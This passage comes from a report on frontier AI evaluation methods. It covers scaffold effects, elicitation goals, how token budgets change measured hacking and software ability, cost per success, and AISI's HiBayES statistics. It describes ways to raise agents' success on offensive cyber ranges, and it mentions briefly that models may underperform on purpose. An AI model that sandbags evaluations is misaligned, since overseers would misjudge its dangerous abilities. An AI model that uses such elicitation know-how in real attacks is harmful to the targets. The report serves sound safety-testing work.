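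The comparison is particularly weak for agents, which AISI tests for hacking ability. A model without tools cannot run code however long its developer trains it, so C′ may not exist. The paper acknowledges this and gives no estimate for many scaffolds. It supports the claim that techniques that need little compute can bring large improvements, but it does not show how much a better scaffold would add in 2026. Developers now train models to use some of the techniques it covers, such as chain-of-thought reasoning, so a tester cannot get the same gain by adding them again.

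### How much scaffolds have added

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives more direct evidence from SWE-bench, a public benchmark in which agents fix faults in real software. It compared the strongest model in a simple ReAct scaffold with the strongest agent anyone had built. The difference was greatest in late 2024, when the best scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The report does not make clear whether this means percentage points or a proportion of the original score.

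In the same data, new models in the simple scaffold had historically performed worse than the best agent of the previous generation. This fits a suggestion in AISI's protocol that elicitation might help forecast what later models will do. By late 2025, however, the gap between the simple scaffold and the best agents had begun to narrow. UK AISI could not tell whether scaffolds were becoming less useful, the benchmark was saturated, or scaffold builders had yet to catch up with the newest models.

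In an elicitation experiment on hacking, AISI researchers spent two weeks changing an agent's command-line tool, adding information about known attack patterns to its prompt, and redesigning it for longer tasks. With the same model and a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the new agent's success rate was nearly 10 percentage points higher. It also needed only about 13% as many tokens as the unoptimised agent to reach a 25% success rate, so a better scaffold can partly substitute for a larger token budget.

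The report is inconsistent about which tasks the researchers used to measure this gain. The main text reports an improvement on AISI's "development set", but the chart caption describes tuning on a separate set of development tasks. If the caption is right, the gain fairly estimates how the new agent would do on similar tasks. If the researchers measured the gain on the same tasks they used for tuning, some of it may be inflation of the kind shown in the worked example.

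Studies from 2026 have mixed results on whether scaffolds still help newer models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collected SWE-bench results for several scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Even the narrower range may overstate the effect of scaffolds, because the lowest score came from Opus 4 and at least one of the higher ones came from the later Opus 4.5. But the range may also be narrower partly because the Opus comparison covered fewer scaffolds and high scores leave less room for differences.

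METR's test was better controlled. It compared Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models, with METR's general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. METR estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. It then recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, almost exactly what chance would produce. GPT-5 had a longer one with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

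The test had some bias in favour of the companies' products. METR looked for technical faults mainly where the products had done much worse than its own scaffolds, and it rescored some correct answers that the software had rejected for containing spaces or line breaks. This bias makes the finding that the products did not beat METR's scaffolds more convincing. METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, which barely changed the result. But the software that connected the products to the tests was still rough, and people normally check both products' work. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply.

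Other 2026 results suggest that scaffolds still matter on some tests. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) used a benchmark of questions that require tools and research, and predicted that scaffolds would make less difference for the most capable models. *Mingbird* (2026) reports that this comparison, by Starace, covered three scaffolds and five models, and that the same model's score differed by up to 28 points between scaffolds. This maximum does not show whether the most capable models were less affected. Scaffolds may matter less on safety benchmarks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* summarises a study by Gringras of six frontier models, in which scaffolds had little effect once the question format stayed the same.

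More complicated scaffolds are not reliably better. *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold, scored about 74% on a checked version of SWE-bench. It also describes a system that started with only a command line and rewrote its own scaffold after studying its runs. New tools raised the score by 3.3 points and long-term memory by 5.6, but the new system prompt on its own lowered it by 2.3.

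These findings are compatible with AISI's, because METR compared ready-made scaffolds on a broad set of mostly technical tasks, while AISI spent two weeks adapting one to hacking. An evaluator who needs a general coding agent can probably start with a simple scaffold. For tests of a specialised danger, the evidence still favours trying to improve the scaffold.

### Ceiling, realistic attacker or fair comparison

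How much effort to put into elicitation depends on what the score is for. Evaluators may want to measure the model's ceiling, the best performance anyone could get from it. Davidson and colleagues argue that tests for dangerous abilities should use the best techniques available, because users will find them eventually. In its 2024 guidelines, METR likewise tells evaluators to use the best-performing version of a model and scaffold.

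No test can establish the most a model can do, however, because someone may invent a better scaffold a month later. AISI acknowledges that it may underestimate models because it often cannot fine-tune them, does not use the maximum possible computing power and does not always build special scaffolds. Even fine-tuning may not bring out a model's full ability. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* points out that a model trained to imitate human solutions might have done better with a strategy that no human would use. A model may also underperform on purpose, which extra tools and better prompts would not necessarily correct.

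Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, under which precautions start before a model reaches a dangerous level. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed even if the model succeeded only 10% of the time. But a buffer can lead to restrictions on models that would never have become dangerous.

A test can also measure what a particular kind of attacker could achieve. UK AISI wants elicitation to reflect differences in attackers' technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. Testers might represent a novice with an ordinary chat product and simple prompts, and a well-funded group with specialists, custom scaffolds and hundreds of attempts.

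This gives officials a more realistic picture of the present danger, but it depends on guesses about who the attackers are. Expert prompts make those guesses harder. When AISI added known attack patterns to its agent's instructions, it supplied knowledge that a novice might lack, so the higher score is weaker evidence of what a novice could do alone. Yet if someone publishes a similar agent, the novice can download it. A result for a weak attacker can therefore go out of date even if the model doesn't change, which is a serious problem for open-weight models because their developers cannot withdraw them.

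Researchers who want to compare models have a third target, a score that reflects little besides the differences between them. Giving every model the same scaffold may not produce such a score, because different scaffolds can suit different models. *Mingbird* cites a study of 66 configurations in which the ranking of frontier models reversed when the scaffold changed. METR's preliminary results also suggested that Opus 4.5 worked better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so using either scaffold for both would have favoured one of them.

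Evaluators could instead give each model the same amount of tuning, measured in working days or in the number of versions tried. This would be fairer to models that need different prompts, but it would take more work, and the results would depend on the tuners' skill. The Network's members agreed that elicitation should match the purpose of a test. If so, a score from a two-week effort to find a model's limits should not go in the same ranking as a score from a standard scaffold, even if both come from the same tasks.

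## How the token budget changes measured capability

An agent stops when its token budget runs out. Evaluators set budgets to keep tests affordable and comparable. Until recently, a larger budget rarely changed the result. In the international exercise on agents, for example, doubling the budget from 2.5 to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. Three AISI publications from 2026 show that this pattern no longer holds for newer models, at least on some kinds of task.

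### Hacking tasks with 50 million tokens

In March, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests that the institute ran alongside Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking abilities. Each organisation used some of its own private tasks and compared models from November 2025 with older ones. AISI limited each trial to 50 million tokens, while Irregular limited its agents to 1,000 turns.

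Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and newer models gained more from the increase than older ones. Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which is a gain of about 5.4 points for each of about 4.6 doublings. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

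This helps explain the earlier null result. The international exercise tested only one doubling of the token budget, with older models, and could easily have missed a gain of a few points.

The long trials were not very expensive. AISI's trials cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60. At that average, five trials on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Irregular's trials cost from under $1 on easy tasks to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest.

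AISI acknowledged that it ran too few trials to estimate success rates precisely. This also makes the 8% figure uncertain, because an agent that solved a task at 30 million tokens might have solved it at 8 million on a luckier run. AISI also could not separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, and it tested only hacking.

### How the June study worked

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether other subjects show the same effect. Inference compute, or test-time compute, is the computing power a model uses while it works on a task, measured here in tokens. The study tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and academic knowledge. It also included earlier data from two of AISI's hacking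 tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

Every model ran in a simple ReAct scaffold with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens on the five main benchmarks and 50 or 100 million on the hacking tests. A conversation can outgrow the model's context window before it uses up a budget that large, so the scaffold used context compaction. Whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier turns. The agent could then continue, but it lost any detail the summary left out.

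In the five main benchmarks, agents could also submit up to 999 answers per trial. After each answer, a standard prompt invited the agent to refine it or try a substantially different approach. If an agent submitted three or more answers in a row that an AI grader judged equivalent, the software ended the trial.

The study compared two kinds of feedback. In one condition, the agent learned whether each answer was correct, and the trial ended at the first correct one. In the other, it was told only that its answer had been saved, so it had to judge whether it had finished. Each model ran five trials per task in each condition.

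McFadyen and colleagues then calculated a cumulative success curve. For trial i, let sᵢ be 1 if any of the agent's answers was correct and 0 if none was, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens it had used when it first gave a correct answer. The trial's own curve is

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise,

and the curve for all N trials is the average:

S(t) = (S₁(t) + S₂(t) + … + S_N(t)) / N.

One set of long trials also gives a success rate for every smaller token budget. If three of five trials succeed, after 0.6, 3 and 8 million tokens, the success rate is zero for budgets below 0.6 million, 20% from 0.6 million, 40% from 3 million and 60% from 8 million. An evaluator with a budget of 1 million tokens would have reported 20%. AISI calls the plot of these rates against budget a capability curve. If the curve is still rising at the end of the test, the final score is only a lower bound on what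 the model can do.

METR describes a weakness of this method in a note on measures of agent ability. People plan differently for a day's work than for a week's, and agents may too. If evaluators told an agent that it had only 1 million tokens, it might choose a quicker approach and solve more tasks within that limit than the long trials suggest. The curve would then be too low at small budgets and would exaggerate the benefit of larger ones. METR does not know how big this effect is.

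### Gains by benchmark

For their main results, McFadyen and colleagues compared the success rate at the study's full budget with the rate at a budget typical of published tests. Where published budgets varied, they used the largest.

| Benchmark | Content | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Full budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
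| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench | Jobs on a command line | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (hard subset) | Replies to medical questions | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The ranges probably show how much the gain varied between models. If so, some models gained over 20 points on the first two benchmarks and others gained almost nothing.

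The FrontierMath result is fragile. It rests on 12 tasks, each worth 8.3 percentage points, so the average gain is about one and a half tasks. The problems also came from the benchmark's public set, which the newer models may have seen in training.

The lack of improvement on HealthBench also needs careful interpretation. All six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, but the rule against repeated answers ended every HealthBench trial without feedback and 99.5% of those with it. Almost no agent came near 10 million tokens. The result shows that models in this scaffold soon ran out of different answers. A scaffold that made them check facts or criticise their drafts might have improved their scores with the same budget.

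In July, AISI's third publication, *More compute, more capability*, reported larger gains on software. Going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. McFadyen and colleagues found smaller gains mainly because they started from larger budgets. Neither benchmark has a standard token limit. Published tests limit TerminalBench by time, from ten minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task, and SWE-Bench Pro by turns, from 50 to 250. McFadyen and colleagues estimated that their own agents had used about 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens by those points on TerminalBench, and 0.5 to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. They measured gains from the top of each range, while the July figure starts near the bottom. On SWE-Bench Pro the two comparisons do not overlap, because one ends at 10 million tokens and the other begins at 16 million.

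Together, the results suggest that software agents benefit a lot from the first 10 million tokens and little from the next 20 million. For TerminalBench, the July comparison is probably closer to ordinary practice. The median time limit is 15 minutes, so agents use far fewer than 7.3 million tokens on most tasks.

The July post also probably reports relative increases, whereas the June study reports percentage points. The post gives a rise of about 22% for maths and academic tasks, but the study's average gains were only about 12 points on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. A relative rise of 25%, for example, would take a success rate from 52% to 65%, a gain of 13 points.

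McFadyen and colleagues also checked which curves were still rising at the full budget. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench, as were all ten on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. But the threshold was low, since a curve counted as rising if its slope was at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens, or 0.3 points over the last doubling. On TerminalBench, two late successes in a model's 430 trials would have been enough.

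### Extra answers, feedback and fresh starts

Some of the improvement came from letting agents answer again. Averaged over both kinds of feedback, the success rate rose from the first answer to the last by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Agents achieved most of the gain within three or four answers on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, but needed 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam.

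Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where extra answers added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. Real users often could not give this feedback, because someone who asks an expert question usually does not know the answer. Hackers can more easily tell whether an attempt worked, because a successful attack gives them access. McFadyen and colleagues consider the feedback most realistic for tasks that come with their own check, such as running code. Even without feedback, raising the budget above the typical 64,000 tokens added about 8 points on Humanity's Last Exam.

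The scoring rule overstates the models' performance in both conditions. An agent gets full credit for a correct answer even if it later replaces it with a wrong one, which is the answer a user who took the last one would get. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer in the trials without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench. They report no fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents usually kept a correct solution once they had found it. That can be true only of the last answer, because the success rate for first answers was 12.7 points below the final level.

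Evaluators can also split a token budget across several short trials instead of using it all on one long trial. The study compared the two approaches by giving either one agent all the tokens or ten agents a tenth each, and counted a task as solved if any agent solved it.

| Benchmark | One long trial | Ten short trials | Total budget at which ten trials overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | About 23,000 tokens |
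| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | About 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million tokens |

Splitting a token budget among several fresh attempts helps once each attempt has enough tokens to finish the task. On long software tasks, ten agents with small budgets may all run out of tokens halfway. Newer models benefited less from splitting the budget, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short trials than with one long trial.

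The HealthBench figure is probably too high. HealthBench scores are continuous, so for this comparison the study counted any score above 0.38 as a success. The grader's errors, measured against two stronger AI graders, had a standard deviation of about 0.24. An answer that deserved 0.30 would therefore pass more than a third of the time through grading error alone, and ten such answers would almost always include at least one pass if the errors were independent. McFadyen and colleagues argue that random errors cancel out over many submissions, which is true of an average score but not of a count of tasks with at least one success.

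*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) examines when to stop a long run and start again. It tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets of 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It compared each system's work at different budgets on the Elo scale, used to rate chess players, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Making independent attempts and keeping the best gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget. This is because ten times the budget allows ten attempts instead of one, and if all eleven are equally good, the best is ten times as likely to be among the ten. All four systems kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but beyond a certain point the gains from each further increase shrank. The paper uses that point to choose how many sessions to run and how long each should be.

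### What newer models did better

A newer model can score higher because it solves new tasks, solves the same tasks more often, or needs fewer tokens to solve them. McFadyen and colleagues measured these effects separately. They defined reach as the share of tasks that a model solved in at least two independent trials. For those tasks, they defined reliability as the share of trials that succeeded, and efficiency as the number of output tokens the model needed for a solution.

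The table gives the estimated difference between the oldest and newest models on a task of average difficulty. The token figures are the study's logarithmic estimates converted into percentages.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Output tokens per solution | Reliability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | No clear change | +61 |
| AISI's capture-the-flag tasks | +49 | 75% fewer | +22 |
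| TerminalBench | +25 | 33% fewer | +15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | No clear change | +22 |
| HealthBench | +10 | 49% fewer | No clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | 19% fewer | +10 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability. This fits the maths and academic benchmarks, but efficiency also improved a great deal in hacking. Newer models solve harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens, so comparing token use across all the tasks each model solved may understate the savings. To allow for this, the researchers repeated the comparison on the 27 capture-the-flag tasks that every model could solve. The newest model still needed about 60% fewer tokens than the oldest.

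Newer models did better on average, but AISI found that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### The Last Ones

The effect of the token budget is easiest to see in long tasks, such as AISI's The Last Ones. This is a cyber range, a simulated network that an agent attacks from start to finish. It has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and must find weaknesses, collect passwords and move between machines to steal data from a protected internal database. AISI counts the steps completed, so a failed trial still shows how far the agent got.

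With 100 million tokens per trial, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 trials, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 trials. By July, four closed models had completed the range, the best of them in 7 of 10 trials, according to the assessment of Kimi K3 that CAISI (2026) published with AISI. Kimi K3 finished in 1 of 10 trials.

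No model has completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. In a test with a budget of 2.5 million, all these models would have had a completion rate of zero, and officials could have concluded that none was capable of it.

It is less clear whether 100 million tokens is enough. In April and again in May, AISI expected even larger budgets to improve results. But in the June study, the later version of Mythos Preview levelled off before 100 million, after completing most but not all of the steps. That finding is inconclusive because it comes from five trials on a single network. The range also has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the successes don't show what a model could do against a well-defended company.

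### Time horizons

AISI also summarises results on tasks of different lengths as a time horizon, which is the length of task at which a model succeeds at a given rate. METR usually uses a 50% success rate, while AISI's main figures use 80%.

To calculate it, AISI first assigns a human completion time to each of its capture-the-flag tasks. It timed experts on over a third of them and relies on experts' estimates for the others. It then runs the model on every task and fits a curve that relates success to length. In the usual logistic form, the probability of success p on a task of length t follows

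ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b ln t,

where a and b come from the data. At p = 0.8 the left-hand side is ln 4, so the 80% time horizon is

t₈₀ = exp((a − ln 4) / b).

At p = 0.5 the left-hand side is zero, so the horizon is exp(a/b). If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours. Horizons are therefore comparable only at the same success rate.

Time horizon estimates depend on the token budget. For its trend estimates, AISI limited each trial to 2.5 million tokens, which gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The July analysis calculated horizons at several budgets, counting a success only if the model achieved it within the given budget. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. For the most capable models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

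AISI explains this by the number of tokens that long tasks require. Across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks, it compared the human completion time with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed. The relationship was roughly a power law,

tokens ≈ c × t^α,

with α between about 0.7 and 1. If α is 1, a task ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. The data covered only tasks that some agent had solved, so tasks that need more tokens than anyone has allowed are missing.

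AISI's rule of thumb is that agents need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Those numbers rise faster than the fitted power law, under which an hour-long task would need at most 60 times as many tokens as a minute-long one. The Last Ones, which needs 30 million tokens for 20 hours' work, fits the power law better. At that rate, about 1.5 million tokens per hour, a 40-hour week would need 60 million rather than billions.

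The token budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and every 67 to 91 days at the smaller one, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. A government that tested only at the smaller budget would overestimate how much time it has to prepare.

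The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, however, because the longest task in AISI's set takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. In May, AISI said that without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were so high that it could not calculate time horizons. The July analysis used a penalised fit, which gives a finite estimate even when a model hardly ever fails, but the estimate then depends partly on the penalty. The steeper trend is also uncertain because it relies on such estimates for the newest models.

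Even the two-hour figure is hard to interpret. GPT-5.5, one of the models in the July comparison, had solved five of the six longest tasks in every trial with only 2.5 million tokens. If its horizon was still about two hours, it must have failed on shorter tasks, which would mean that the time a task takes humans was a poor guide to how hard it was for the model.

The rise from 40 minutes to 4 hours is stronger evidence, because both figures lie within the range of task lengths. A separate analysis by Lyptus Research similarly found that GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the budget increased from 2 to 10 million tokens, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

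A low budget can still be useful. AISI kept the 2.5 million token limit because it made old and new models comparable and left room for failures. Sometimes a low budget does not change how models compare. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched, on hacking tasks, closed models released four months earlier, and it still matched them when the budget rose to 50 million tokens.

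### Choosing a budget by cost per success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring the expected cost per success, which reflects what an attacker would have to spend. It is the total cost of all trials divided by the number of successes, or c/p if an average trial costs c and succeeds with probability p. In one of Irregular's tests, a model exploited a misused encryption scheme in 1.7% of trials, but each trial cost $3.81, so a success cost about $224. On a harder task, the success rate was higher, at 4.16%, but each trial cost $40.18, so a success cost $965.

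A model with a success rate of 1.7% may still be a concern, because many criminals could afford a cost per success of $224. Cost per success is a useful measure for attackers who can try repeatedly and choose among many targets. It is less useful for an attack on one well-guarded network, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders. If a model never succeeds, the cost per success is undefined, and Irregular recommends reporting how much the evaluators spent before they gave up.

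AISI suggests calculating the cost per success at several token budgets. With a very small budget, agents rarely finish and each success is expensive. A larger budget brings the cost down at first, but eventually most of the extra tokens go to agents that are hopelessly stuck, and the cost rises again. An invented example with 100 trials, at $0.20 per million tokens, shows the pattern:

| Budget per trial | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
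|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2 | $100 | $50 |
| 10 million | 10 | $194 | $19 |
| 20 million | 16 | $368 | $23 |
| 50 million | 20 | $860 | $43 |

AISI recommends looking for the lowest point of this curve, which is at 10 million tokens here. That budget is sensible for estimating what an attack would cost, because an attacker could give up at that point and start again. But it is too small for finding the model's limits, because the success rate at 50 million tokens is twice as high, and the late successes may include tasks that no agent can solve with fewer tokens. For The Last Ones, 10 million tokens would produce no complete attacks.

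Cost per success also reflects price differences between models, which a token budget does not. AISI reports that, at the developers' list prices, a 100-million-token trial of The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Tests with the same token budget can therefore represent attackers with very different financial resources. Because prices fall quickly, Irregular suggests publishing token counts alongside dollar costs.

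For tests of a model's limits, AISI is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets. The idea is to increase the token budget until the model's performance stops improving, so that a low score reflects the model and not the budget. Readers of published results can rarely check whether the budget was large enough. Of 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues examined, 42 did not give a token budget.

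AISI also hopes to predict results at large token budgets from trials with smaller ones. A simple method would be to extend the logarithmic trend from small budgets. This would overestimate agents whose gains shrink as they go on, as happened in *When Agents Slow Down*. It would underestimate results for complete attacks on The Last Ones, because every result below 30 million tokens is zero and the trend would stay flat.

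## HiBayES, the UK institute's hierarchical Bayesian method

Larger token budgets make each trial more expensive, so evaluators can run fewer. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, May 2025, revised July 2025) presents AISI's method for analysing the smaller sets of results. The method builds statistical models in which the estimate for each group of results also uses data from related groups. The international exercise on agents later used it for its main analysis.

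### Few, costly and uneven results

In some tests, solving a single task costs hundreds of dollars, according to UK AISI's *HiBayES*, a summary of the method. Evaluators may therefore have only a few trials per task, and more results for some subjects than for others.

The results also have several levels. Trials belong to tasks, tasks to subdomains (often a single benchmark), and subdomains to domains such as coding. Several AI models usually attempt the same tasks.

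A hierarchical model gives each group of trials its own estimate and pulls that estimate towards the average, more strongly when the group has little data. This is called partial pooling, and it is a compromise between two simpler methods. Calculating one success rate from all the trials lets the largest group dominate, while analysing each group separately gives a very noisy estimate for a group with five trials.

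The Bayesian part of the method helps with decisions about thresholds. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a rule that treats an AI model as worrying if it answers more than 25% of a test's questions correctly. A score of 25.1% would trigger the rule and 24.9% would not, although the difference could easily be luck. A Bayesian analysis instead gives the probability that the model's true success rate is above the threshold. If a model succeeds in 6 of 20 trials and the prior treats every rate as equally likely, that probability is about 74%. Officials must still decide how high the probability must be before they act.

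### Partial pooling by hand

Suppose an agent has succeeded in roughly 40% of trials on several groups of hacking tasks, and evaluators now test it on a new group. A Beta(4, 6) prior can stand in for the earlier groups. A beta distribution describes how plausible each possible success rate is, and this one affects the estimate as much as ten extra trials with four successes would. After s successes in n trials, the estimate is

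(4 + s) / (10 + n).

| Result in the new group | Raw success rate | Estimate | Weight on the group's own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0 | 4/15 ≈ 0.27 | 1/3 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 9/15 = 0.60 | 1/3 |
| 50 of 50 | 1.00 | 54/60 = 0.90 | 5/6 |

A mediocre agent could succeed in five out of five trials by luck, so the estimate stays well below 1. It moves closer to 1 after fifty successes in a row, which are much harder to explain by luck.

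In this example the evaluators chose the strength of the prior themselves, whereas a full hierarchical model estimates that strength from how much the groups differ. If the agent's success rate had been close to 40% in every earlier group, the prior might be Beta(40, 60), and five successes in five trials would give an estimate of 43%. If the rates had ranged from almost 0% to almost 100%, a prior such as Beta(0.4, 0.6) would fit better, and the estimate would be 90%.

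Partial pooling assumes that the evaluators have no reason to expect the new group to be different from the others. This can be a problem in safety testing, because an agent may be unusually good at one dangerous kind of task, and with only five trials, partial pooling would make that ability look smaller. Reporting the raw counts next to the estimates would help readers notice such cases.

### Building the statistical model

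HiBayES uses generalised linear models, which extend ordinary regression to outcomes such as success and failure. The simplest version for several domains starts with the number of successes Yⱼ in the nⱼ trials of domain j:

Yⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ).

The symbol ~ means "follows the distribution", and pⱼ is the unknown success rate. The binomial distribution gives the probability of each number of successes if the trials are independent and have the same chance of success.

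The next step converts pⱼ to log-odds with the logit function:

logit(pⱼ) = ln(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)) = ηⱼ.

A success rate must stay between 0% and 100%, but ηⱼ can take any value. An ηⱼ of 0 corresponds to a rate of 50%, 1 to about 73% and 2 to about 88%. Analysts can therefore add up the effects of the AI model, task difficulty and other factors without predicting an impossible rate.

A third line connects the domains:

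ηⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ).

μ is the average across domains and σ is the spread between them. When the domains are similar, σ is small and the model pools them strongly, which pulls each estimate toward μ. A larger σ leaves each estimate closer to its domain's own data. Analysts can add subdomains by repeating this step, with each subdomain varying around its domain's value.

The analysts then need priors for μ and σ. In their first example, Luettgau and colleagues gave μ a Normal(0, 1) prior, which on its own puts a 95% probability on rates between about 12% and 88%. For σ they used a half-normal prior (a normal distribution without its negative half) with a scale of 0.1.

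The HiBayES paper recommends testing priors before looking at the results, by simulating data from the priors and checking that the data look plausible. This can expose a prior that is less neutral than it seems. For instance, a Normal(0, 10) prior for log-odds looks vague, but it puts almost two-thirds of its probability on success rates below 1% or above 99%.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed results to give the posterior, the distribution of plausible parameter values after the test. The posterior for these models rarely has a simple formula, so HiBayES uses Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling. A chain moves from one set of parameter values to another and spends more time where the posterior probability is high. If 95% of its samples for a success rate lie between 0.44 and 0.49, that range is a 95% credible interval. HiBayES normally reports the narrowest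 such range, called the highest posterior density interval.

By default, the software runs four chains. Each discards 2,000 samples while it adjusts to the problem and keeps the next 2,000 to 4,000. Analysts then check that the chains have converged, meaning that they all describe the same distribution:

- The sampler should report almost no divergences, which are warnings that it could not follow the shape of the posterior.
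- R̂, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, should be close to 1.
- The effective number of samples, which allows for the similarity of successive samples, should be at least the number kept from one chain.
- Plots of the four chains should overlap and show no drift.

Passing these checks shows only that the sampling worked. The statistical model may still describe the data badly, so analysts also compare its predictions with the real results and try alternative models.

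### Example 1: one AI model in two domains

In the first of three examples in Luettgau and colleagues' paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions once each.

| Domain | Questions | Estimated success rate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1,257 | .47 | .44 to .49 |
| Reasoning | 6,768 | .84 | .83 to .85 |

The raw average over all 8,025 questions is

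(1,257 × .47 + 6,768 × .84) / 8,025 ≈ .78.

Pooling all the questions gives an overall score much closer to the reasoning score than to the coding score, because the test had more reasoning questions. Luettgau and colleagues report that the hierarchical model's overall estimate is about .66, midway between the two domains. That estimate is more sensible if coding and reasoning matter equally, but an evaluator could get the same number by averaging the two domain scores. They accept that this simpler average might fix the imbalance, but argue that it would not give a reliable standard error.

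Whether it does depends on what the evaluator wants to know. For the average of these two domains alone, the standard error is less than one percentage point. An estimate for domains in general rests on only two observations, −0.12 and 1.66 on the log-odds scale, and a conventional 95% interval for the mean based on them covers almost every success rate from 0 to 100%. The paper's overall interval is wide, roughly spanning both domains, but it is still far narrower than that, so the additional precision must come from the priors.

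The prior for σ also fits this example badly. It puts 95% of its probability on a spread below 0.2, yet the two domains are 1.78 apart. With thousands of questions, the prior hardly changes the domain scores, but it affects the overall estimate more because only two domains contribute to it.

The Bayesian and conventional intervals are almost the same when both are set at 95%. Luettgau and colleagues warn that the conventional error bars in their plot are much narrower than the Bayesian intervals, but those bars show only one standard error, or a confidence level of about 68%, while the Bayesian intervals are set at 95%. Conventional 95% intervals would run from .44 to .50 for coding and from .83 to .85 for reasoning.

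They also object that a t-test, which checks for a difference between two averages, would require them to discard data or pad the smaller domain. This is true only of the paired t-test, which compares two results for the same item. The coding and reasoning questions don't form pairs, and the unpaired t-test accepts groups of different sizes.

### Example 2: two AI models on four benchmarks

The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on the four benchmarks that make up the two domains. The statistical model has three levels. Each AI model has an overall ability, its domain scores vary around that ability, and its benchmark scores vary around the domain scores.

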